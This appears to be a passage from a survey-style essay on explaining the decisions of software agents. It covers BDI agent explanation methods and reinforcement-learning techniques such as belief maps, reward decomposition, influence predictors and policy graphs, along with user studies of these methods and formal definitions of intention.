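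Treating the rules as an ordered choice recovers part of the missing reason. Winikoff's algorithm would then add that the agent had no belief that there was a fire, because the fire rule came earlier and failed. It would still leave out the danger of an explosion, because that rule comes after the chosen one. The programmer could instead write the priorities as nested if-then-else statements, but the code would not mark which parts are goals and which are beliefs, so someone would have to document that separately.

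An agent also needs a memory to explain what it did earlier, and making the agent keep its own record can change its behaviour. Suppose a firefighting agent records each action after performing it. It puts water on a fire, but sees a victim and starts a rescue before recording the action. When it returns to its old plan, it tries to extinguish a fire that is already out, and later steps such as informing headquarters may fail. If it records each action beforehand, an interruption can leave it with a record of an action it never performed.

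The designers dealt with this by combining each action and its update into one step that can't be interrupted. This keeps the record consistent with the actions but makes the agent less responsive. One of their rules puts the entire rescue into such a step, so the firefighter couldn't switch to another plan until the rescue was over. The program also records "no fire" after the agent puts water on the fire, without checking whether the fire is out.

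A separate explanation module avoids these disturbances, but it brings back the maintenance problem from expert systems. A programmer may change the rule that puts explosions first and forget to update the module. The designers considered recording decisions in the interpreter instead, so that the code that makes each choice also logs it, but this required modifying the programming platform.

Rodriguez and colleagues later built this kind of recording into SARL, another language for programming agents. Their design, TriQPAN, divides each decision into five parts: trigger, query, process, action and notify. An event triggers the decision, and the agent then looks up the information it needs, selects and performs its actions, and sends a notification that includes all of this. A database stores the notifications. Each one can trigger the next decision, so adopting a goal leads to a decision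 about activating it, and activating it leads to a choice of plan. Programmers who use SARL's goal engine therefore get the records with little or no extra work.

They also require that each decision depend only on its trigger and the information it looked up. The same inputs then always produce the same actions, so a tester can rerun a decision from its record and check that the result matches. This rerun is the unedited replay that Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend as a control.

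### AgentSpeaX explains the plans that ran

Even with a complete record, an explainer can make mistakes if it interprets the record using the general plan library. A plan in the library is a template that an agent may use many times in different situations. *AgentSpeaX*, by Winikoff and colleagues, instead uses plan instances, each of which records a plan with its actual values and when the agent adopted it.

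Including times in an explanation solves a problem with recursion, where a plan includes its own goal as a step. In one example, a cleaning robot has the goal of checking a series of locations. If there is no garbage at the current location, one plan for that goal is to move on and then check again. If someone draws this as a tree, the checking goal appears beneath itself and the tree never ends. An explanation without times would also contradict itself, because the robot acted first on the belief that there was no garbage and then on the belief that there was.

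In their test run, the robot finds no garbage at time 1 and moves on. At time 2 it finds some and picks it up. When asked why, the explainer gives reasons that include:

- At time 1, the robot was checking locations and believed there was no garbage.
- At time 2, it believed there was garbage.
- At time 2, it had the goals of taking the garbage, making sure it had picked it up and carrying it away.
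- At time 2, it could not use the plan for locations without garbage.

The times remove the contradiction, but the explanation still gives the presence of garbage twice, as a reason for the chosen plan and as a reason against the other. Times would also help explain the interrupted firefighter's actions. An explainer could report that he set out for the house because of the fire and saw the victim only later.

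The explainer is a separate program, and the agent reports its actions, goals, beliefs and plans to it while the agent runs. Another agent can send a message asking why an action happened at a given time, or why it happened instead of an alternative. The reply contains the set of reasons, so agents can explain their actions to one another as well as to people.

The test robot uses Jason, a language that tries plans in their written order and adopts the first that applies. This order does not necessarily reflect what the agent valued, so for Jason programs the explainer reports a preference only when it has separate information about one.

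AgentSpeaX assumes that each action appears in only one plan instance, so the programmer has to give any copies different names. The firefighter's program would need this change because going to the house is part of both the water plan and the rescue. AgentSpeaX can use an action's preconditions and effects only if someone has stated them, and Jason programs usually omit them. It can trace simple inferences, such as from smoke and sounds to a fire, but not ones that involve recursion or the absence of a belief.

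Winikoff and colleagues argue that these limits may make an explanation less specific or add extra reasons, but never make it wrong. That follows from the rules if the record is correct. They haven't yet tested the whole process, because they translated the robot's record by hand into the explainer's input format. The explainer also doesn't fully cover plans that start when a belief changes, so in Jason it might not fully explain why a firefighter starts a rescue on seeing a victim.

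### Several explanations from one log

The reasons in these examples use the programmer's names and concepts, which may not suit the person asking. Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2025), in *A multi-level explainability framework for engineering and understanding BDI agents*, propose three levels of explanation, all built from the same log. Their example is a household robot that fetches beer for its owner and enforces a daily limit. The table shows the explanation of a refusal at each level.

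| Level | Reader | Account of the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation | Programmer | Twelve log entries, including the owner's message, the choice of plan and the sending of the reply |
| Design | Designer of the system | The robot adopted the goal of getting the owner a beer, found no plan it could use, adopted a plan for handling the failure and told the owner |
| Domain | Owner | The robot found that the request would break the daily limit and refused it |

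Two sets of rules connect these accounts. Mapping rules turn patterns of events at one level into an event at the level above. For example, the log entries "plan selected" and "intention created" together become "new intention" at the design level. Explanation rules connect events within a level, linking an action to an intention and that intention to a goal. A reader can follow these links without knowing about the levels below.

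Yan and colleagues also require the levels to agree. If one design-level event explains another, the log entries behind the first must explain those behind the second. This would stop a simplified account from introducing a cause that isn't in the detailed one. But the sample rules in their paper don't meet this requirement. At the design level, a new intention explains an action, so the entry "plan selected" should help explain that action in the log. Their implementation-level rule explains the action only by the creation of a goal. They describe that rule as a simple example that needs improvement, and the mismatch shows that using one log doesn't guarantee that the levels agree.

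The beer robot example also shows how much an explanation can depend on names. In the design-level version, the robot refuses because it is following a plan called "too_much_beer", which makes the reason obvious. In the running prototype, the same plan was labelled "p__3", and the explanation didn't show that the daily limit was involved. The first explanation was informative because of the plan's name, which has no effect on what the robot does.

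The robot's message to its owner misstates the rule the program follows, even though both use the same stored limit of 10 beers. The message says that the Department of Health doesn't allow more than 10 beers a day, but the program as written refuses only when the owner has already drunk more than 10, so it serves an eleventh.

The last entry in the sample log is similarly misleading. It records that the robot removed the goal of getting the owner a beer because the goal was "achieved", although the owner never got one. A Jason programmer may understand that the goal gets this status when the failure plan completes, but anyone else would misread it.

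The prototype produces only the implementation and design levels. For the domain level, experts would need to decide which events matter to users, which ones explain others and how they correspond to events in the design. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that different experts could choose different correspondences. An explanation for the owner would therefore take its events from the real run but its causal claims from the experts. This resembles the compromise in the Security Assistant and has the same maintenance problem.

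### When a language model writes the plan

These methods work because programmers write the plans in advance, with conditions and alternatives that an explainer can inspect. Some newer BDI agents instead use a language model to write plans while running. Winikoff and colleagues warn that this may make the agents' behaviour harder to trace because the generated plans "lack stable symbolic structure".

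Suppose a language model gives the firefighter a plan to open the back door and then search the basement. A trace can record the plan, the beliefs the firefighter held when he adopted it, and each step he carried out. If someone asks why he searched the basement, the explainer can answer that this was the second step of his plan to save the victim. It can't explain why the plan included the basement or why he had to open the door first, because those choices came from the language model and the trace contains only their result.

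Winikoff's algorithm would also have little to report. It finds many of its reasons, such as failed conditions and preferences, by looking at the branches that the agent rejected, but a plan written for a single occasion may have no other branches. The programmer could ask the model which alternatives it rejected and why, but the answer might describe things that had no effect on how it wrote the plan. XPLAIN avoided this problem by saving its reasons as it wrote the code.

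In a summary with the same title as their earlier paper, Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2026) suggest that their framework could also cover agents that run on language models. They propose adding a level that describes such an agent in terms of concepts like beliefs and goals, but leave this to future work. In a Jason agent, the goals at the design level come from goals that the interpreter used, but for a language model, someone would first have to show that the goals in the description affected the plan.

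## Recording what a learning agent expects to happen

A programmer writes a firefighter agent's goals into its program, but an agent that learns by reinforcement learning has no such list of goals. It tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. The designer decides what earns a reward, for example 10 points for reaching a door and minus 10 for falling down the stairs, but does not write a plan for getting to the door.

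### What a Q-value leaves out

Many of these agents learn Q-values. The Q-value of an action is the total future reward the agent expects if it takes that action now and follows its usual policy afterwards. Later rewards count for less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 that is two steps away adds only 8.1. In symbols, for action a in state s:

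Q(s, a) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ the next one, and so on. After training, the agent takes the available action with the highest Q-value.

The Q-values are this agent's decision representation, so an explainer that reports them is faithful. But "left scored 4.0 and right scored 3.7" is even less useful to a listener than one of MYCIN's rules, because each score is a single total of all the rewards the agent expects and doesn't show them separately.

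The rest of the agent may not help either. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (Ashton and Franklin, 2025) discusses agents that learn by trial and error without building a model of the world. Such an agent looks up which action to take and can't predict what the action will change. Ashton and Franklin still think it can act intentionally, because training made it more likely to do whatever brought reward. But they argue that it can't explain its own actions, and that an accurate explanation requires access to the environment where it learned. They cite Herbert Simon's example of a woman who has solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle but can't explain her solution without the puzzle in front of her or a model of it in her head.

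### Two futures with the same value

Suppose a parcel robot with a discount factor of 0.5 is at a fork. If it goes left, it earns nothing for the turn and then collects a parcel worth 8 points. If it goes right, it collects a parcel worth 2 points on the turn and then another worth 4.

- Left: 0 + 0.5 × 8 = 4
- Right: 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4

Someone who knows only that the robot's chosen action had a Q-value of 4 can't tell which parcels it was going for.

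Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, based an impossibility proof on a tie like this. Their agent first chooses between two actions that earn nothing and lead to different states. In each of those states, one action earns 2 points and the other earns 1. With no discounting, both starting actions have a Q-value of 2, but the best future after each passes through a different state. Any method that infers the intended outcome from the Q-value has to give the same answer for both actions, so it is wrong about one of them. Yau and colleagues conclude that when a task has more than one best policy, nobody can guarantee a correct post hoc account of the outcomes a conventionally trained agent intended.

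This conclusion is broader than the example supports. The proof shows only that a single value isn't enough to recover the future. Someone with the whole agent and a copy of its environment could make the agent take the first action and watch what it does next. Even in the proof's example, the Q-values in the second state show which action comes next.

Such a simulation shows what the agent will do, but Yau and colleagues wanted to know what its training had led it to expect. These can differ if the agent learned from unrepresentative experience or if the world has changed since training. Inferring goals from the agent's behaviour has a similar limitation.

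### Learning the expected states alongside the values

Their remedy is to keep the missing information while the agent learns. For every action in every state, a table called a belief map, H, records how often the agent expects to visit each state and take each action there, with later visits discounted. Each new experience updates both the Q-value and the belief map:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

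H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [1(s, a) + γ H(s′, a′) − H(s, a)]

In these rules, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action with the highest Q-value there. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the old estimate. The term 1(s, a) is a table with a 1 for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else. The rules are the same except that the first adds the reward the agent has just received and the second adds 1(s, a), which records the visit it has just made.

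The table below follows the parcel robot as it learns about going left, with α set to 0.5 and every entry starting at 0.

| Trips to the left | Q-value of going left | Recorded visits to the fork | Recorded visits to the large parcel | Visits × rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.125 × 8 = 1 |
| Many | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 8 = 4 |

On the first trip, the robot's Q-value for collecting the parcel moves halfway from 0 to 8, reaching 4. On the second, that value is discounted by half at the fork, so the target for going left is 2, and the Q-value for going left moves halfway from 0 to 2, reaching 1. The robot updates the visits with the same arithmetic.

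In every row, multiplying the visits by their rewards gives the Q-value. Yau and colleagues prove that this always holds if the agent stores its values in tables, both tables start at zero, and each action in each state has a fixed reward. The two sides start equal, and each update moves them by the same fraction towards equal targets, so they stay equal. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, which start from random numbers. Yau and colleagues warn that a belief map learned by a network could misrepresent an agent's intention, and people might then assign blame incorrectly.

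Agreement with the Q-value is also a weak check, because different records can add up to the same value. The finished record for going right contains one visit to a state worth 2 points and half a visit to a state worth 4, which also comes to 4. If someone swapped the two records, both would still match their Q-values. States without rewards don't affect the total, so a record could include any number of visits to empty streets and still match. The better reason to trust a belief map is that it was learned from the same experiences as the Q-values, with the same next action assumed at every step.

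The robot acts by comparing Q-values and never reads the belief map, so the map is a separate representation, though much better grounded than a programmer's captions. Like XPLAIN's record of how it wrote the Digitalis Advisor, the map explains how the decision-making mechanism came to be. To test that explanation, someone would have to change the agent's training experiences and retrain it.

Yau and colleagues tried belief maps on three small problems. In blackjack, they compared a well-trained agent with one that had learned from a small, fixed set of past experiences. The poorly trained agent stopped drawing cards too early. Its map showed that it did so because it overestimated its chance of going over 21, which they could not have learned just by watching it play.

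In a task where an agent drives a taxi, the map at first showed several possible routes, then narrowed to one as the taxi approached its destination. At one point, the best and second-best moves led to different but equally good routes, an example of the tie in the proof. In the third task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, the map differed from a simulation because the agent received only rounded measurements. The simulation gave a single exact future, while the map was spread over many possible ones.

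### Splitting the number the agent acts on

A designer can instead build the Q-value from parts that people can understand. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, by Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, gives the agent one Q-value for each kind of reward. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the kinds include crashing, landing safely and burning fuel. The agent adds up these Q-values for each action and takes the action with the highest total, so it uses the recorded quantities every time it acts.

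To explain why the agent preferred one action to another, the explainer subtracts the parts of one from the parts of the other. With invented figures, the comparison between firing the main engine and doing nothing might look like this:

| Kind of reward | Advantage of firing |
|---|---|
| Avoiding a crash | +12 |
| Landing safely | +8 |
| Staying upright | +3 |
| Main-engine fuel | −13 |
| Getting closer to the landing pad | −2 |
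| Total | +8 |

Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten the explanation by finding the fewest advantages that outweigh all the disadvantages. The disadvantages total 15 points. Avoiding a crash is worth only 12, but avoiding a crash and landing safely are worth 20 together. The explainer then finds the fewest disadvantages that make both advantages necessary. Fuel is enough, because its 13 points exceed the 12 for avoiding a crash. The short explanation is that firing the engine helped to avoid a crash and land safely, which outweighed the fuel used.

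Replaying this decision takes only arithmetic. Without the advantage for avoiding a crash, the total falls from 8 to −4, and the agent would do nothing instead of firing. The explanation doesn't show why the network estimated that advantage at 12.

The parts can also be wrong about the future. An earlier method called HRA trains each part as if the agent will next do whatever is best for that kind of reward alone. In a small grid world, an HRA agent stopped directly below a treasure chest and kept walking into a wall until the game ended. Taking the treasure would have ended the game, while the parts predicted both gold and treasure if the agent stayed. Those predictions were based on separate routes, one for each reward, and the agent never followed either route.

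Juozapaitis and colleagues consider such explanations misleading because the parts don't reflect what the agent will earn by following its policy. That makes them misleading as forecasts, but the agent did add up those numbers. "It expected gold as well" is therefore a faithful account of why it stayed by the wall, just as "I read my battery as low" is faithful even when the sensor is faulty. Their method trains every part on the action with the highest total. They prove that the parts converge to the correct values for the best policy if the values are stored in tables and the agent has enough experience.

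Another way to split a Q-value is by time. In *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2024) train a network to predict the reward at each of the next N steps, plus one number for all the reward after that. In their example, a drone can go down to collect four coins worth 1 point each, or up to reach a treasure chest worth 4. The discount factor is 0.95.

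| Route | Now | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |

Without the discount, both routes would be worth 4, so the drone goes down only because the coins come sooner. It uses the predictions when it acts, because it adds them up to choose its route. But it uses only their sum, so moving some of the predicted reward to a different step would not change its choice if the sum stayed the same.

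Training adjusts the first prediction to match the reward the agent has just received, and each later prediction to match the discounted prediction one place earlier in the next state's list. Towers and colleagues also tried training the network on the sum alone, but it didn't learn the correct list. This fits the parcel robot example, since many lists have the same sum.

Further training converted existing agents that played Atari video games. The converted agents scored slightly higher than the originals in Breakout (399 against 387), Space Invaders (1,444 against 1,324) and Ms. Pac-Man (2,756 against 2,433), but took about 10% fewer steps per second. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the agent predicted that firing immediately would bring a reward sooner than waiting but make no lasting difference, so a developer can see that the choice hardly mattered.

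These predictions explain the converted agent. Its Q-values were close to the original agent's but not identical, so a developer who used the predictions to explain the original agent would again be relying on a separate representation.

Some training methods, such as PPO, produce a policy that selects actions and a critic that predicts future reward. The critic helps improve the policy during training but doesn't choose the actions. Towers and colleagues also give a version of their method for this kind of prediction. A developer who applied it to a PPO agent's critic would get a list of expected rewards that the agent doesn't use to choose its actions.

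### Predictors that play no part in the choice

In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022) leave the agent unchanged and train extra networks called influence predictors. Each one learns from the agent's experiences but receives only one kind of reward, such as the penalty for falling down the stairs. Penalties usually count as positive numbers, so a high value means a strong influence, whether good or bad.

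If a user asks why the agent went down instead of up, the system simulates both routes and compares the average influences along them. It then describes the difference, perhaps by saying that the upper route passes close to the stairs and that going down "feels safer".

The agent never uses the predictors, so the case for their faithfulness rests on how closely their values match the agent's. In Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, Alabdulkarim and colleagues combined the predictors' values and found an average error of 3.13% compared with the agent's own, over nine runs with the same agent and map but different starting points. However, they had trained the agent with PPO, so these values were predictions of future reward, which a PPO agent doesn't use when it chooses an action. The low error therefore shows that the two sets of predictions rated each situation similarly,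 but not that they would lead to the same action.

Alabdulkarim and colleagues did compare actions in MiniGrid, a simpler grid world. The combined predictors favoured the agent's action 72% of the time, and a classifier trained on their outputs matched it 76% of the time. Agreement rose to 83% in states where at least one influence exceeded a set threshold, and above 90% at higher thresholds. The MiniGrid test is more relevant to explaining actions, but because the two tests used different games, we can't tell from them how much better the predictors are at matching values than actions.

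Part of the disagreement may come from the predictors' shorter time horizon. In MiniGrid, their discount factor was 0.5, while the agent's was 0.99. A reward ten steps away therefore kept about 90% of its value for the agent but only 0.1% for a predictor.

The MiniGrid predictors have the same weakness as HRA. Each one predicts a single kind of reward and assumes that the agent will next take the action that leads most strongly to it. The stairs predictor, for example, assumes that the agent will head straight for the stairs. It therefore measures how easily the agent could fall, which may be quite different from the risk under the agent's actual policy. "Going down feels safer" could then describe the map fairly without being the agent's reason for going down.

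### What people learned from the explanations

The parts of a Q-value can be hard to use even when they are faithful. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested them on 124 people with no training in AI. The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game, predicted its next target at 14 points, and then described how it made decisions. One group saw bars for six kinds of reward after each prediction. Another saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the scene that most affect a value. A third group saw both, and a fourth saw neither.

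People who saw both kinds of explanation described the agent significantly better than people who saw neither. Neither kind alone produced a significant improvement. No group's predictions got better over time, and at three of the 14 points, people with both explanations made the worst predictions and people with neither made the best. Those with both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

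The bars did help some people find a fault. They often showed large expected penalties for harming friendly units, even when the agent was attacking an enemy. The agent had learned to expect these penalties during training, when some of its random moves hit friendly units. The random moves stopped after training, but the penalties stayed in the totals the agent used to choose its targets. Only eight participants noticed the fault, and all of them had seen the bars.

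Alabdulkarim and colleagues tested their explanations on 81 people, who had to predict which way a MiniGrid agent would go around a wall. Some of the coloured shapes on the map were dangerous, and the participants weren't told which. The experimenters made sure everyone's first guess was wrong, then gave an explanation and asked for two more predictions.

| Explanation | Both later predictions correct | Found it useful |
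|---|---|---|
| Influence predictors | 85.7% | 81.0% |
| Average Q-values of the two routes | 66.7% | 47.6% |
| Map of the agent's values | 63.2% | 31.6% |
| None | 55.0% | Not applicable |

For predictions, the only statistically significant difference was between influence predictors and no explanation. The influence explanations also named the dangerous shape, which was what participants needed to work out, while the Q-value explanations gave two numbers. A caption by someone who knew the game's rewards might have helped just as much. The result is good evidence that people can use this kind of sentence, but it isn't good evidence that the sentence is faithful.

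In the more recent *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making*, Towers (2025) showed 100 people explanations of agents with different goals in Ms. Pac-Man and asked them to pick the right goal. Explanations about the future were significantly more effective than the two baseline methods, and people preferred them. One of the explanations about the future used a language model to summarise the predicted rewards for readers without technical knowledge, and some versions of its prompt included information about the game. The agent adds up the predicted rewards when it acts but does not use the summary, so the language model could introduce a reason that had no effect on the agent's choice.

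## Inferring goals from behaviour after the fact

Belief maps and influence predictors learn from an agent's own experiences, so only someone who can train or run the agent can use them. An auditor examining another company's robot may have only recordings of it. She can still guess the robot's goals from its recorded behaviour and test whether her guesses predict what it does next. Her explanations will come from a separate goal representation, but one she can test, unlike a programmer's captions.

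### Replaying a fighter pilot's decision

*Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* (Johnson, 1994) describes Debrief, a program that explained the decisions of a simulated fighter pilot. More than 6,000 rules fired during a typical mission, and the software that ran the pilot didn't let a program inspect its own rules. Debrief therefore had to find out by experiment what had affected each decision.

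During the mission, Debrief recorded changes in the pilot's working memory, which held the facts the pilot was using at the time. Afterwards, a user could pick a line from a summary, such as "I started using my weapons", and ask for an explanation. Debrief restored the recorded situation, disconnected the pilot from the flight simulator and reran the decision to check that the result was the same. It then reran the decision with one fact removed each time, and concluded that a fact had mattered if the pilot did something else without it.

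Explaining the use of weapons took seven of these altered replays. Two showed that the other aircraft mattered, and five showed which facts about it mattered, including that it was hostile and that the rules of engagement allowed the pilot to fire. The replays also showed that the pilot might have flown closer instead.

Harbers and colleagues complained that Debrief had no access to a player's actual beliefs, but the version Johnson describes had some, because it copied facts from the pilot's memory and used the pilot's own rules for the replay. Its explanations were faithful about the facts they cited, though its method of removing one fact at a time can miss a cause when another would have led to the same action, as with the delivery robot's recall order.

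A list of the facts that affected a decision does not establish the agent's motive. Suppose one pilot fires to protect a ship and another fires to add to its tally of aircraft shot down. Both need a hostile target and permission to fire, so removing either fact stops both of them. A tester could tell them apart by having the enemy turn for home, since only the second pilot would chase it. Telling two motives apart may require a situation quite different from the one the user asked about, but Debrief only removed facts from a single decision and kept the pilot's current task, intercepting the aircraft, the same throughout.

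### Counting what an agent does

Watching an agent in many situations makes it more likely that one of them will reveal its goal. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues do this with intention-aware policy graphs, which can be built without access to the agent's program or rewards. They tested the method on Overcooked, a video game in which two agents put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, collect it in a dish and deliver it to a service counter. They recorded 1,500 games of up to 400 steps each.

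The observer first chooses a short list of facts to describe each moment, such as what the agent is holding, whether the soup is ready and which move leads towards the counter. Moments with the same facts count as the same state. The observer then counts how often the agent took each action in each state and where it ended up:

P(s′, a | s) = times the agent took action a in state s and reached s′ ÷ times it was in s

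These states and probabilities make up the graph. Next, the observer guesses what the agent might want. A desire d consists of a set of states S_d and an action a_d that would fulfil the desire in any of them. To fulfil the desire to deliver soup, for example, the agent must use the "interact" action while at the counter holding soup.

An agent's behaviour can immediately rule out some guesses about its goals. In one kitchen, an agent never delivered soup when it had the chance, although it often acted on the other desires the researchers had proposed.

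An agent is rarely in a position to fulfil a desire immediately, so the method also works backwards from those moments. The intention score I_d(s) is the probability that an agent now in state s will go on to fulfil the desire:

I_d(s) = sum over paths from s to a state in S_d of P(path) × P(a_d | last state)

P(path) is the product of the probabilities of the path's steps. The sum leaves out any path that fulfils the desire partway through, so that two deliveries don't count as twice the intention.

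The table shows the calculation for a made-up agent, using 400 recorded moments. Each recording ends when the agent delivers the soup or has stood idle for a while.

| State | Times seen | What happened next | Intention to deliver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the ready soup with a dish | 100 | Took the soup 60 times, went idle 40 times | 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45 |
| Carrying soup | 60 | Reached the counter 50 times, went idle 10 times | 0.83 × 0.90 = 0.75 |
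| At the counter with soup | 50 | Delivered it 45 times, went idle 5 times | 0.90 |
| Idle | 190 | Stayed idle | 0 |

If someone asks why this agent took the soup, the explainer compares the scores before and after the action. Taking the soup raised the intention to deliver from 0.45 to 0.75, so the answer is that the agent took the soup to deliver it. When an action can lead to several states, the explainer averages their scores, weighted by how likely each state is.

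The listener also sets a commitment threshold, C, which is the lowest score that counts as an intention. The researchers then measure two things. Interpretability is the share of the time when the agent has at least one intention by this standard. Reliability is the probability that it will fulfil an intention once the explainer has attributed it. For the made-up agent:

| Threshold | States with an intention | Interpretability | Reliability |
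|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Beside the soup, carrying it, at the counter | 52.5% | 64% |
| 0.5 | Carrying soup, at the counter | 27.5% | 82% |
| 0.8 | At the counter | 12.5% | 90% |

A sceptical listener can set a high threshold and get fewer explanations, but the agent will more often do what they predict.

With a threshold of 0.5, the best result for a real agent came from a kitchen where the two agents had to pass items over a counter. One agent had an intention 77% of the time and fulfilled it with 91% certainty. In a cramped kitchen with one pot, the agents that specialised in delivering soup had an intention only about 15% of the time, because they seemed idle for most of the game.

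*Policy Graphs and Intention* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which an agent in the cramped kitchen is holding a dish beside a pot of finished soup. Its intention to deliver the soup is 0.505, meaning that it succeeds about half the time from there. The explanation for using "interact" is that this raises the intention by 0.08 on average. When asked how the agent plans to deliver the soup, the explainer picks the most promising next state at each step and lists the actions: interact, go right, go down, interact. This is a best case, but a second version of the algorithm samples many possible futures and includes the failures.

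The researchers looked into those failures and suggested that the first agent was leaving the delivery to its partner, which was close to the dishes and often picked one up, leaving it unable to cook. That may be right, but they had also stopped training before the agents reached their best policy, and they say that some of the behaviour was erratic. An agent that had learned badly might walk away from the soup just as often.

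### High scores without motives

The intention score measures how likely an outcome is, given how the agent and its surroundings usually behave, but an outcome can be likely for reasons unrelated to the agent's goals.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues included an agent that chose every action at random. It rarely reached a state with an intention above the threshold, but when it did, the attribution was highly reliable, because random moves from those states were enough to fulfil the desire eventually. An explainer would report that the agent intended to cook or deliver, and the prediction would usually come true, although the agent had no goal.

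Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, traces this problem to the formula, which combines the agent's choices with what the environment allows. A high score may mean that the agent is pursuing the outcome, that the outcome is easy to reach, or both. She proposes also calculating the "potential intention", the highest score the agent could reach if it chose every action to fulfil the desire. The made-up kitchen agent has a score of 0.45 beside the soup. If its attempts to take and deliver the soup always succeeded, its potential intention would be 1, so the low score would come from its choices. If the route to the counter was blocked half the time, its potential intention would be about 0.5, and the agent would be doing nearly all it could.

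This helps explain low scores more than high ones. When random moves are enough to bring about the outcome, both the score and its maximum are high, and the agent appears fully committed to it. An auditor would also need the lowest score any policy could produce, because if even an agent trying to avoid the outcome would usually bring it about, a high score is no evidence of a goal. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) also proposes separate measures of agency and intention, to help determine responsibility after an autonomous system causes harm.

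A related problem is that an observer who keeps adding desires until every action has a purpose will also find purposes for accidents. If two agents often collide in a narrow corridor, "to bump into its partner" could pass the same threshold as "to deliver soup". Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, however, see no drawback in adding desires, since each one can increase the share of behaviour that the explainer can account for.

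### Turning the graph into an agent

A policy graph estimates how likely the agent is to take each action in each state, so a program can also use it to play the game. At each step, the program looks up the current state and samples an action using those probabilities. If the program scores much worse than the agent, the graph has missed something that the agent's behaviour depended on.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues made copies using four lists of facts. The table shows how far each copy's average score was above or below the original's, for an agent trained to work with a human-like partner. (The paper's formula subtracts in the opposite direction, but its discussion of the results fits the signs shown here.)

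| Facts in the description | Cramped kitchen (original: 251) | Divided kitchen (original: 108) |
|---|---|---|
| Own hands, pots, directions to items | −61 | −108 |
| Also what the partner is holding | −35 | −108 |
| Also where the partner is | −25 | +1 |
| All of these | −7 | +9 |

In the divided kitchen, the first two copies lost the original's entire score, and including the partner's location restored it. An explanation that left out the partner's location would therefore have omitted information the copy needed.

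Gimenez-Abalos (2024) goes further in *Towards Explainable Agent Behaviour*, arguing that if the copy and the original perform equally well, the graph's explanations "must capture the same processes the original agent does". That doesn't follow, for several reasons that the results illustrate.

Two agents can earn the same score by doing different things. The last copy in the table did slightly better than the original, and the longer paper acknowledges that such a result casts doubt on the explanations, because the graph may have captured a different policy. Partners in Overcooked also share a score. In another kitchen, one pair scored 102 points although the human-like partner did all the work, so a copy of the other agent could have matched the score by standing still.

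The random agent is an even clearer case. It had no reasons for a graph to capture, yet in all three kitchens with published comparisons, every copy scored within one point of the original.

Even if a copy chose the same action as the agent in every situation, we still wouldn't know the agent's motive, as with the firefighter in the basement. The copy chooses actions from the recorded frequencies and never uses the proposed desires, so someone could delete "to deliver soup", or replace it with "to bump into its partner", without changing what the copy does. The test can show that a description of the states is too poor to reproduce the behaviour, but it can't show that the goals in the explanation are right.

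### Guaranteeing the outcome

Forecasts also can't distinguish an aim from a side effect. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) give the example of Bob, who sets fire to his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He knew both would happen but intended only the payout. Ward and colleagues test whether he intended an outcome by asking what he would do if it were certain anyway.

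Suppose the insurance pays 100 and losing the garage costs Bob 30, so starting the fire is worth 70 to him and doing nothing is worth 0. If the insurer were going to pay regardless, doing nothing would be worth 100 and he would not start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If Alice's car were going to burn regardless, doing nothing would still be worth 0 and he would still start the fire, so he didn't intend to destroy the car.

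Some actions have several reasons, and guaranteeing one of the benefits isn't enough to change the decision. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to reduce her tax. Suppose each benefit is worth 10 to her and the donation costs 12, so giving is worth 18 overall. If she were guaranteed one benefit whether or not she gave, keeping the money would be worth only 10 and she would still give. If she were guaranteed two, keeping it would be worth 20 and she would stop.

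The definition therefore uses the smallest sets of outcomes that would change the decision if they were guaranteed. Any two of Alice's benefits form such a set, so she intended all three. Giving also signs her up for a newsletter, but that was a side effect, because guaranteeing it adds nothing to any set. Searching for sets also handles overdetermination.

These calculations use the agent's own values and beliefs, which an outside observer can't see. Ward and colleagues therefore give a second, behavioural definition that requires only watching what the agent does. Let M be a causal model of the environment, and let Γ(M) be the policy the agent adopts in it. Let M_Y be the same environment, except that the outcomes Y happen as they did before, whatever the agent does. The agent intended those outcomes if

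Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M_Y)

and no smaller set would have changed its policy. The full definition can also guarantee an outcome in some circumstances and not others, because an agent may intend something only on certain occasions.

They applied this to CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs through a level to collect a coin. In the original version, the coin is always at the right-hand end. An observer who built a policy graph from those levels would see the agent reach the coin repeatedly, and would give it a high intention to collect coins. But when researchers put the coin in front of the agent, it kept running to the end of the level. By the behavioural definition, getting the coin was not enough to explain the run. A second agent, trained with coins in many places, no longer headed for the end when the coin was in front of it, so getting the coin was one of its intentions.

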